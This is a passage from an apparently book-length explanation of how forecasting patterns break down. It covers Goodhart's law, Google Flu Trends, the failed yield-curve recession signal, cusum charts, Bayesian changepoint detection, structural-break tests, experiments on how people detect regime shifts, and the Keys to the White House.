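Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. He was thinking of the relation between interest rates and the quantity of money, which had looked stable until the Bank tried to exploit it. Lucas's argument is narrower because it covers only changes in people's expectations, whereas a measure can also fail because people cheat. But it makes more definite predictions. In Lucas's example, the constant should fall by 0.4 for each extra point of expected inflation, and a policy that nobody notices should not move the line.

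### Trading on a published pattern

Patterns in share prices should be especially fragile, since investors can remove them by trading on them. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published predictors of share returns. In the years the original researchers studied, the average strategy based on one of these predictors earned 0.58 per cent a month. McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26 per cent below that level between the end of those years and publication, and 58 per cent below it after publication.

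They treat the 26 per cent as an upper limit on the part of the original return that was luck or selective reporting, because some of that fall may have come from traders who learned of the pattern before it appeared in a journal. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the papers. Consistent with this, returns fell less after publication where the shares were costly or risky to trade, and trading in the affected shares increased.

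But the ratios that Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann mined from company accounts also lost about half of their return, even though most were unpublished. Something that weakened all these patterns, such as cheaper trading, may therefore explain part of the fall. McLean and Pontiff's estimate held up when they allowed for a general decline over time, so publication probably accounts for some of the loss, but perhaps not the full 32 points.

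### Google Flu Trends

A pattern can also stop when nobody is responding to it. In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), took about two weeks to arrive.

Google's engineers built Flu Trends by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and keeping 45 of the terms. The search was almost purely empirical, and it turned up terms about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. The engineers removed those by hand, but some of the remaining terms were probably also tracking winter rather than flu. When swine flu spread outside the usual season in the spring of 2009, the system missed it.

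Google revised the system that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The political scientist David Lazer, who examined the failure with three colleagues, reports that the system overshot the peak of the 2012–13 season by 130 per cent. Over the two years, its average error was more than 50 per cent larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures.

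Many people blamed alarming news coverage, which might have led healthy people to search for flu. That could help explain one winter, but the overestimates lasted two years, and the revised system had coped with the coverage of swine flu. Lazer's team thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce extra searches about flu without any extra illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the errors, which suggests the changes played a part. But Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders could not check which had gone wrong.

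The same system probably failed for two different reasons. The 2009 miss looks like overfitting, while the later overestimates look more like the result of a regime shift in how people searched.

The searches still contained useful information. When Lazer's team combined Google's estimates with the CDC's late figures and corrected for recent errors, the average error was about a quarter lower than with the CDC figures alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. That year Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou described a replacement called ARGO, which also combines searches with official reports. ARGO recalculates each search term's weight every week from the latest two years of data, so a term that stops tracking flu soon loses its influence. In tests on data from 2009 to 2015, it was more accurate than both Google Flu Trends and projections from official reports alone.

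### Growth that reaches a limit

Sometimes the growth itself uses up the conditions that allowed it. A new product spreads quickly while most people don't have it, then runs out of customers. The usual model is the *logistic* or S-shaped curve, in which

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

where N is the present size, K is the limit and r is the growth rate when N is tiny. At 1 per cent of the limit, growth has slowed by only 1 per cent. These three series all start at 1 and double each period at first:

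| Period | No limit | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

At period 5 the series differ by about 3 per cent, but by period 15 the largest is 34 times the smallest. A forecaster at period 5 has six measurements, each with an error of perhaps 5 per cent. Suppose the true limit is 1,000, and she compares the true curve with the exponential closest to it. Her measurements will typically give a likelihood ratio of 1.02 in favour of the true curve, which is too small to tell the two apart. By period 8 the ratio is about 17, but the series has already reached a fifth of its limit.

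Some limits give even less warning. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 ran at 5 million cycles a second, and by 2004 Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion. At that rate of growth, chips would have reached about 620 billion by 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 billion. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could switch faster without overheating if designers also lowered the voltage. By the early 2000s the voltage was close to one volt, and at much lower voltages the transistors leaked too much current when they were off. An engineer watching the voltage could see the limit approaching while speeds were still rising on trend.

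Growth can also slow without a fixed ceiling, as world population growth did when birth rates fell.

### The recession that did not follow

The best-known recent failure, of a warning sign for recessions, is harder to classify. The US government usually pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for three months. When the ten-year rate falls below the three-month rate, economists say that the *yield curve* has inverted. Campbell Harvey's doctoral dissertation in the 1980s proposed inversion as a warning of recessions.

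Yield curve inversions had an excellent record of predicting recessions. The Axios journalist Matt Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, counts eight recessions between 1969 and 2020 that followed an inversion, with no false alarms. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* goes back to 1955 and uses the one-year rate instead of the three-month rate. It finds that inversions preceded all nine recessions but also gave a false alarm in the mid-1960s, when the economy only slowed.

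Such a record does not show why inversions come before recessions, and there are several explanations. One is that investors who foresee a recession expect the Federal Reserve to cut short-term rates, so they accept a lower long-term rate now. In that case the yield curve reflects a coming recession without causing it. Harvey took roughly this view when he told Duke Today (2019) that the curve summarises sentiment. Phillips gives another explanation, in which inversions help to cause recessions. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so an inversion reduces their profit on new loans and they lend less.

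The yield curve inverted in November 2022, after the Federal Reserve quickly raised short-term rates to fight inflation, and stayed inverted until 2025. No recession had followed by late 2026. Unemployment on 10 November matched its lowest level in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Four US recession gauges show no alarms at Nov. 10 check* (2026).

#### Was the recession late?

In January 2023 Harvey himself expected a false signal. In Bloomberg's *Pioneering Yield-Curve Economist Sees US Able to Dodge Recession* (2023), he said that employers were still short of workers, that investors expected inflation to fall, and that the indicator was now famous enough to make companies cautious in time to avoid a recession. A year later he was less sure, and in Research Affiliates' *The Fed's Wait, Wait, Wait, Then Drip, Drip, Drip Strategy* (2024) he called it premature to declare a false signal after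 15 months, because the last four recessions had begun an average of 13 months after the inversion. *The tail wags the dog* (Ma, 2024) reports that by August Harvey was citing a range of 6 to 23 months.

That range ended in October 2024. Menzie Chinn, an economist who has studied the indicator for years, wrote in *Bond Yields* in September 2026 that most people would now agree its signal was a false positive.

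Harvey's point about fame is a version of the Lucas critique, but it is difficult to test. A slowdown, a mild recession and no recession would all be consistent with companies cutting back in response to an inversion. He could point to weak business investment in 2023, although the economy grew by 2.5 per cent that year. Econlib (2024) similarly argues that the central bank would respond to any infallible warning of a recession by cutting rates, and so prevent it.

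#### Was it always weaker than it looked?

If a yield-curve inversion led to a recession only 80 per cent of the time, there would still be a 17 per cent chance of eight successes in a row. One of the eight was the 2020 recession, which began with a pandemic that bond investors could hardly have foreseen in 2019. Econlib attributes that success to luck.

In *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise*, written at the Federal Reserve months before the inversion, Engstrom and Sharpe (2022) criticised the attention paid to the gap between ten-year and two-year rates. investingLive (2022) quotes their conclusion that its apparent power was "probably spurious". In *The Near-Term Forward Yield Spread as a Leading Indicator* (2019), they had proposed using the near-term forward spread instead, which measures how far markets expect short-term rates to move over the next year and a half. This spread also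 turned negative in late 2022, so it would not have prevented the false alarm.

#### Did something change?

Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises a study in which Chinn and Laurent Ferrara try several ways to fix a recession model based on the yield curve. On a measure of how much of the variation in recessions it explains, the yield curve alone scores 0.33 with data up to 2019 and 0.26 with later years included. Adding the expected change in unemployment removes the false alarm for 2024, but the model then misses the recession of 2008–09.

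Adding the *debt service ratio*, the share of income that borrowers spend on repayments and interest, raises the score to 0.57 and removes the false alarm. The revised model also predicts no recession in 2024 when Chinn and Ferrara fit it only to data from before 2020. It misses the 2020 recession, as a good financial indicator arguably should. On this account, the old rule left out a condition, since an inversion is dangerous mainly when borrowers already spend a large share of their income on debt.

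Chinn and Ferrara already knew about the missing recession when they chose to add the debt service ratio, though other researchers had proposed it in 2018. In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Mufan Chen tried the ratio in eight countries, fitting the models to data up to 2021 and testing them on later years. Forecasts improved in five countries and got worse in three. If the ratio were useless and each country's result were a coin toss, forecasts would improve in five or more countries 36 per cent of the time. For Germany, Chinn and Ferrara find that the ratio explains the missing recession, but Chen finds that it raises the predicted risk.

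A delayed recession doesn't explain the miss, at least by the lead times Harvey gave. Choosing between the other two explanations is harder because there has been only one clear miss. The debt explanation is the most promising, but its best evidence comes from the case it was meant to explain.

A new disagreement between two versions of the indicator may help. On 1 December 2026 the ten-year rate was only 0.19 percentage points above the two-year rate, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026). But in late September Phillips put the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates at about one percentage point and rising. If only the first gap turns negative, the two versions will give opposite forecasts.

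### Conditions to watch

Someone who knows only that a pattern has held must wait for it to fail. A proposed mechanism also tells a forecaster which conditions to check in the meantime:

| Pattern | What it needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher inflation, higher output | People don't expect the inflation | Surveys of expected inflation; wage contracts tied to prices |
| A strategy based on investors' mistakes | Few investors know about it | Publication; a rise in trading in the shares |
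| Flu searches track flu | People decide for themselves what to search for | New features in the search engine |
| Faster processors | Room to lower the voltage | The voltage of the newest chips |
| Inversion, less lending, recession | Banks pay market rates for the money they lend | Interest on deposits |
| Inversion, expected rate cuts, recession | Investors expect cuts because the economy is weakening | Whether they expect inflation to fall instead |

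The last two rows could have been useful in 2023. In early 2024, Harvey noted that savings accounts paid about 0.5 per cent on average, while short-term market rates were around 5 per cent. Many banks were still borrowing cheaply, so an inversion should have hurt their lending less than the bank explanation assumes. Harvey was more pessimistic because savers were moving their money out of the banks, which would leave less to lend. Under either reading, a forecaster has something to measure before it is clear whether a recession will come. Investors also expected inflation to fall, which gave them a reason to expect rate cuts without a recession.

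A list like this will produce false alarms too. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012, and most probably had no effect on searches about flu. Knowing the mechanism helps the forecaster pick out the few that would change what a person with a cough types. But it doesn't help with a link that nobody has thought of, so the forecaster still has to check the forecasts against what happens.

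The shopkeeper's first warning might be a planning notice for the marina, months before it opens. She shouldn't drop her rule immediately, since the council may refuse permission or the crews may keep coming to her. But she could order less stock for the spring, and she would know to suspect the marina if sales were then poor in a week when the river was high.

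## Deciding that a pattern has broken down

Once the marina has opened, the shopkeeper has to decide how many poor weeks are enough to drop her rule. If she drops it after the first, she will sometimes throw away a pattern that still works, but if she waits for ten, she may spend more than two months stocking up for crews who no longer come. With any one method, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay, but some methods detect a breakdown much sooner than others for the same rate of false alarms.

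To put her errors on a common scale, each week she subtracts the actual takings from the forecast and divides by the standard deviation of her errors. Over two years of forecasts, that has been $320, a good deal more than her first five weeks suggested. In the spring week when the line predicted $1,940 and the shop took $1,300, the shortfall was $640, so she records an error of +2.

The obvious rule is to wait for a miss too large to be luck, such as three standard deviations in either direction, but this can be slow because it ignores smaller misses. If nothing has changed and the errors follow a normal distribution, a miss that large happens about once in 370 weeks. If the marina takes only some of the crews and lowers her average takings by one standard deviation, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, puts the average wait for such a miss at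 44 weeks.

### Adding up the misses

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the misses up. To use his *cumulative-sum chart*, or cusum, the shopkeeper keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes each week by the rule

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is this week's error, and k is an allowance she subtracts each week so that small misses don't accumulate. If the total S would fall below zero, she resets it to zero, because otherwise a long run of good weeks would push it low enough to hide later bad ones. She declares an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

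Suppose the marina opens at the start of week 5:

| Week | Error z | z − 0.5 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes in week 10, although no single miss was larger than 2.1. The total was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the trouble began in week 5. She can also estimate how far her takings have dropped. The total rose by 5.4 in six weeks, or 0.9 a week. Adding back the weekly allowance of 0.5 gives an average shortfall of 1.4 standard deviations, or about $450 a week.

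If a break lowers takings by δ standard deviations, one week's error multiplies the odds of a break by a number whose logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). For a drop of one standard deviation this is z − 0.5, which is what she adds each week. The total S is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of such a drop, counted from the starting week that makes the ratio largest. A total of 5 corresponds to a ratio of about 148 to 1. The δ/2 term is also the reason for the usual advice to set k at half the size of the shift one wants to catch. In *Statistical Process Control* (2026), Bourazas notes that a chart with this k detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

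A ratio of 148 to 1 sounds decisive, but the chart restarts whenever the evidence turns against a break, so chance gets many attempts. These are the average waits for a chart with k = 0.5 that looks only for shortfalls:

| Limit h | Weeks to a false alarm | Weeks to detect a drop of 1 | Weeks to detect a drop of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
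| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising the limit by one nearly triples the wait for a false alarm but delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation drop by only two weeks, because the total climbs by half a point a week on average after the drop. If she also keeps a second total to watch for unexpectedly high takings, false alarms at h = 5 come twice as often, about every 465 weeks.

The chart detects small changes much sooner than the single-miss rule, in 10 weeks rather than 44, but detects large ones slightly later. After a drop of three standard deviations, the single-miss rule takes 2.0 weeks on average and the chart takes 2.6. Quality engineers therefore often run both.

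These figures hold only if the errors are independent and she knows their usual size. If three weeks of bad weather keep the crews at home, the misses will cluster and the chart will give more false alarms than the table shows. The 931 weeks is also only an average, so even if nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 5 per cent.

### The probability of a break

The cusum formula doesn't account for how often patterns of this kind break, so the base-rate problem arises again. Suppose they break about once in 25 years. With h = 5, the shopkeeper's chart gives a false alarm about once in 18 years, so more than half of her alarms will be false. With h = 6, false alarms come about once in 49 years, and roughly two-thirds of her alarms will be real.

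A Bayesian calculation includes the rarity of breaks from the start, in the form of a *hazard rate*, the probability that a pattern still in force breaks during the next period. Say the shopkeeper also forecasts her takings for the whole summer, once a year, and gives the pattern a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year. Her errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. They centre on 0 while the pattern holds and on 1.5 after it breaks. An error of z then has a likelihood ratio of

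e^(1.5z − 1.125)

in favour of a break, which is 6.5 for an error of +2.

- Before the first summer, the probability of a break is 4 per cent, or odds of 0.042. An error of +2 multiplies the odds by 6.5 to give 0.27, a probability of about 21 per cent.
- Before the second summer, she allows for the chance that the pattern has broken since. The probability becomes 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.04, or about 25 per cent. Another error of +2 raises it to about 68 per cent.

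The probability falls back to 42 per cent if the third summer's forecast is exactly right, and rises to 94 per cent if it is another miss of +2.

The answer depends heavily on the hazard rate:

| Hazard rate per year | After one miss of +2 | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 6% | 33% | 77% |
| 4% | 21% | 68% | 94% |
| 10% | 42% | 86% | 98% |
| 20% | 62% | 94% | 99% |

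Two people who see the same two misses can therefore both calculate correctly, yet one can put the chance that the pattern has broken at 5 per cent and the other at 94 per cent. More misses bring their estimates closer, but slowly. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent needs about two more misses to reach the same conclusion as someone who starts at 4 per cent, and with yearly data that takes two years.

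The distribution of the errors also matters, especially for a single large miss. An error of +4 has a likelihood ratio of about 131 under the normal distribution, which would raise the probability of a break from 4 to 85 per cent. But suppose that in one year out of 50 a freak event, such as a flood, pushes the error to anywhere between −5 and 5, whether or not the pattern has broken. The ratio for +4 then drops to 9 and the probability to 27 per cent. The same allowance barely affects the two misses of +2, which still bring the probability to 67 per cent, because freak events are a less plausible explanation for two moderate misses in the same direction than for one very large miss.

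### When the size of the break is unknown

The shopkeeper assumed she knew what a broken pattern would look like. Usually nobody does. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), Adams and MacKay solved this by keeping track of the *run length*, the time since the last break. Their method holds a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a new value arrives:

1. For each run length, forecast the next value using only the data since that break.
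2. When the value arrives, multiply each run length's probability by the probability that its forecast gave to the value.
3. Move a share of each result, equal to the hazard rate, to a run length of zero. The rest goes to a run one period longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If the pattern holds, forecasts based on long runs are accurate, and long runs keep most of the probability. After a break, those forecasts are wrong, and the probability moves to short runs, which use only recent data. The next forecast averages the forecasts from all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so the forecaster never has to declare a break.

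Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962. They assumed that breaks came on average every 250 measurements, 250 trading days (about a year) and 1,000 weeks (about 19 years), respectively. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero where the measurements jumped. For the other two, they marked events such as the 1973 oil embargo on the charts but gave no measure of how well the method did.

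They did not estimate the hazard rates from the data or show results for other rates. Later users have often treated the rate as a setting to adjust, and *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes it as a way to control the detector's sensitivity. Adjusting the rate is reasonable for an engineer who can try several settings on thousands of past readings, and the method is still being extended to such data. *BLAST* (2025), for example, adapts it to sequences of images. Adjustment is less useful to a forecaster with one yearly series, who has to get the hazard rate from somewhere else.

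### Where a hazard rate can come from

One source is the record of similar patterns. To find out how often technological progress jumps, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected 38 historical trends, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, for short messages. On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of such a jump.

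A forecaster should not simply put 0.1 per cent into the formula. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) warns that the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit for similar trends. But the figure covers only enormous upward jumps. A trend that slows down, or gets ahead by 20 years, has also broken for most purposes, and including such cases would raise the rate. Grace also found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. Such a change is closer to a regime shift, and a forecaster who watches only the level of a trend may be slow to notice it. She calls this finding a quick observation and gives no yearly rate for such changes.

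The count also depends on which pattern is assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. Grace thinks warships of the period more closely followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

A pattern's age gives a rough check on its hazard rate, the chance that it will break down in a given year. A pattern with a hazard rate of 10 per cent has about half a per cent chance of lasting 50 years. At 4 per cent the chance is 13 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is 61 per cent. A long record is therefore evidence against a high rate, but weaker evidence than it seems, because people mostly choose to rely on patterns that have already lasted.

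Knowing the mechanism behind a pattern can help a forecaster decide when to change the rate. The shopkeeper's 4 per cent may be sensible for an ordinary year, but in the year the marina opens she might raise it to 30 per cent. A single miss of +2 would then make a break 74 per cent likely. Raising the rate this sharply is justified if the reason is news about the marina rather than the miss itself, which the likelihood ratio already takes into account.

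### Looking back for a break

Economists more often test for breaks in records they already have. The standard test for a break at a known date comes from Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The economist fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

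F = [(E₁ − E₂)/k] ÷ [E₂/(n − m)]

E₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, and E₂ is the sum with two. There are n observations, k coefficients that may change at the break (this k is not the cusum allowance), and m coefficients in all.

The simplest test compares two averages. Suppose the shopkeeper's forecast errors averaged 0 in the 75 weeks before the marina opened and 0.7 in the 25 weeks after. The standard error of the difference is √(1/75 + 1/25), or 0.23, so the difference is 3.03 standard errors. The test statistic is the square of that number, 9.2. The threshold at the 1 per cent level is 6.6 when the date of the possible break is known, so she has good evidence of a break.

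Suppose she has never heard of the marina and finds the date by trying every week from the 15th to the 85th and keeping the one with the largest statistic. The largest of 71 statistics will often be high by luck, just as the best of two hundred series will track her takings. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how high it has to be. For one coefficient at the 1 per cent level, the threshold is 12.2, so her 9.2 no longer passes. This correction is milder than Bonferroni's, which would set the threshold at about 14.5, because neighbouring dates split the records in almost the same way and hardly count as separate tests.

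This gives her a practical reason to know about the marina. She can use the lower threshold if she takes the date from the council's records, but not if she picks it by looking at a graph of her takings, even if she tests only that date.

In *Structural Breaks* (2012), Hansen shows that a break found by searching can look more certain than it is. He tested a seven-coefficient model for forecasting American economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1 per cent threshold of 26.7. But Andrews's thresholds assume a large sample and stable explanatory variables. When Hansen simulated data with no break, keeping the real explanatory variables, a statistic that large appeared about 11 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a break was weak.

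However, the simulations easily confirmed a break in the variance of the errors, which fell from about 15 to 5 in the early 1980s. A forecaster who had missed this break would have made much the same forecasts, but with error bands that were too wide.

Estimating the date of a break is harder than detecting the break. For the growth model, the best-fitting date was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90 per cent range from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave 1981 to 2011. A series may also have several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding them either all together or one at a time. The one-at-a-time method splits the data at the first break and tests each part again. For a forecast, usually only the most recent break matters.

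These tests are weakest for recent breaks. Economists normally don't search for a break in the first or last 15 per cent of the sample, because a line fitted to a handful of points is unreliable. With 100 weeks of records, the shopkeeper could not search the last 15, which are the weeks she most wants to know about. Andrews proposed another test in 2003, which compares the latest few errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. It suits a forecaster better, but with a few weeks of data it can still detect only a large change.

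### How well people detect breaks

Most people who rely on a pattern do none of this arithmetic. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how well people manage without it. They mention two companies that made opposite mistakes about a change. Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips, which it wrongly expected the industry to adopt. Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American bicycle market.

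In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time. The computer started with a bin of mostly red balls, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers. Each person did this for 18 sequences and learned afterwards whether and when the switch had happened.

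Massey and Wu varied the hazard rate and the mix of colours in the bins, and told participants both. The hazard rate was 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent per draw. The bins were 60, 75 or 90 per cent one colour, so a blue ball multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, 3 or 9. Participants therefore had everything they needed to calculate the right answer.

Participants changed their answers too little from one setting to another. When the bins were very different and switches were common, a blue ball should typically have raised the probability by 23 percentage points, but the median answer rose by 12. When the bins were similar and switches were rare, the probability should have risen by 6 points, but the median answer rose by 2. People's responses differed by only about 9 points between the two settings, when they should have differed by about 17.

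Massey and Wu also fitted a model to find what values people seemed to be using. In each case the second row follows from their estimates:

| Hazard rate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if it were | 3.4% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 10% |

| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if it were | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

*System neglect* is the tendency to respond mainly to the immediate evidence and too little to the process that produced it. People therefore tend to underreact when breaks are common and signals are clear, and to overreact when breaks are rare and signals are noisy.

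The pattern is relative. When measured directly by how far they revised their answers, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, and only the degree varied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people fail to adjust to their circumstances than that they generally overreact to noise. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which compared settings with the same correct answer to rule out random error as the cause, and in a third, which asked people to predict the next ball.

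Later experiments extend the system-neglect model to more realistic tasks. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, people forecast the next value in a series, as a company does with its sales. They overreacted to errors in stable series and underreacted in unstable ones, and the overreaction hurt their performance more. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* applies the model to people who set prices, whose attitude to risk also matters. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a study of 30 people, the model again described both overreaction and underreaction well.

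This suggests that the shopkeeper should distrust her instincts most when the river has been reliable for years and her weekly takings are erratic, because that is when she is most likely to overreact to one bad week. Unlike her, Massey and Wu's participants knew the hazard rate and what a switch would look like, yet they still made little use of the rate.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose she concludes that the pattern has broken. If she discards the records from before the marina and fits a new rule to the weeks since, after a month she has only four records to use, and an average of four noisy numbers is unreliable. The old records are biased because they describe conditions without the marina, but there are many of them.

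Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it can pay to keep some old data. Take the simplest case, in which she wants the new average and estimates it from v₂ weeks after the break and v₁ weeks before it. If the average moved by δ standard deviations, the expected squared error of her estimate, measured in units of the weekly variance, is

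(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² × δ² + 1/(v₁ + v₂)

The first part is the bias from the old data, and the second is the noise from having too few observations. With four weeks of new data:

| Size of the break | No old weeks | 4 old weeks | 100 old weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.09 |

After a small break, her estimate is best if she keeps about four old weeks, though keeping all hundred is still slightly better than keeping none. With four new weeks, any old data make her estimate worse if the break is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations.

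Pesaran and Timmermann find that data from before a break are more useful if the break was small, if there is little new data, or if the series became noisier at the break. These results are for a simplified model, and a forecaster seldom knows the size or date of a break accurately. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also propose averaging forecasts based on data that start at different points in the past. They expect this to work better for small breaks than choosing a single starting point.

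Hansen thinks complicated procedures gain little. He reads their simulations as showing that splitting the data at the estimated break and using only the later data works about as well as any other method. This is probably right for a break as large as the shopkeeper's, but a break can change some parts of a relation and leave others unchanged. If the marina has taken the boat crews but not the walkers, her old records are still the best guide to how much more she sells on a public holiday.

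### Acting before the answer is clear

After two bad summers, the shopkeeper thought there was a 68 per cent chance that the pattern had broken. She can combine the forecasts from the old and new rules instead of choosing one. Suppose the old rule forecasts $40,000 for the next summer, and the new one $35,500. Allowing for the chance of a break in the coming year, the probability that the pattern will have broken by next summer is 69 per cent. Weighting the two forecasts by their probabilities gives about $36,900. This forecast has the smallest expected squared error, and it changes gradually as evidence comes in.

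An average is less helpful when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to renew a contract with a supplier of bottled gas. Then she should compare the costs of the two mistakes. She should act as if the pattern has broken when its probability exceeds

cost of abandoning a good pattern ÷ (that cost + cost of keeping a broken one)

If cancelling the contract by mistake would lose her $1,000 in sales, and renewing it by mistake would leave her with $4,000 of unsold gas, the threshold is 20 per cent. After one bad summer the probability is 21 per cent, so she should cancel. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 80 per cent and she should wait for a third bad summer. Two people who agree about the probability but face different costs can therefore be right to act two years apart.

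She may also be able to wait for more evidence, for example by taking a three-month contract from a supplier at a slightly higher price. The extra cost may be worth it when the probability is near her threshold.

All these rules work only if she does not change them after seeing the results. Once a forecast has failed, it is easy to find a festival to blame, or to decide that the limit of 5 should have been 6. So before the season starts she could write down:

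- the usual size of her errors, and the values of k and h
- which weeks she will leave out, such as those when the lock-keeper's log shows the lock closed
- how likely she thinks a break is in the coming year, and why
- what she will do at an alarm, such as halving her order of bottled gas
- what would make her return to the old rule

People most often get the second item wrong. A reason for leaving out a bad week is fair only if it would also have excluded a good one. For example, if she leaves out the week of the festival when takings are poor, she must also leave it out when they are excellent.

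Forecasters who used the yield curve had no agreed deadline of this kind when it inverted in November 2022. Harvey may well have been right to wait before calling the signal false. But if forecasters had written down his upper limit of 23 months at the start, they would have known to count a miss in October 2024.

The last item on the list matters because some alarms will be false. After switching, the shopkeeper can keep calculating the old rule's forecasts without acting on them. She can also monitor the new rule more closely at first by starting its cusum at h/2 instead of zero. For a two-sided chart with h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation error in the new rule from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, but shortens the average wait for a false alarm only from 465 weeks to 430. If the old rule then forecasts better than the new one for, say, ten weeks, she should reconsider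 whether the marina took her customers.

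## Events with few or no precedents

The shopkeeper gets a new result every week, so within a few months she can test a rule, see it fail and fit another. Americans elect a president once every four years, and decades may pass between large earthquakes on a stretch of fault, so people who forecast such events have only a handful of past cases. Weather forecasters have many past cases, but they sometimes face a storm stronger than any in their records.

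### Thirteen questions and 31 elections

In 1981 the American historian Allan Lichtman teamed up with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Soviet geophysicist who worked on earthquake prediction. Keilis-Borok looked for yes-or-no features that distinguish the periods before large earthquakes from quiet ones. The two men applied his method to presidential elections, treating a win for the party in the White House as stability and a loss as an earthquake. The result was the *Keys to the White House*, 13 statements that each favour the governing party if true:

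| Subject | Keys |
|---|---|
| Politics | The party holds more House seats than after the previous midterms; nobody seriously contests its nomination; the sitting president is running; there is no significant third party |
| Economy | There is no recession during the campaign; growth over the term at least matches the previous two terms |
| Record at home | The government has made major policy changes; there is no sustained unrest; there is no major scandal |
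| Record abroad | There has been no major failure; there has been a major success |
| Candidates | The party's candidate is charismatic or a national hero; the challenger is neither |

If six or more are false, the governing party should lose. Lichtman says the rule fits the popular vote in all 31 elections from 1860 to 1980, the ones he and Keilis-Borok used to develop it.

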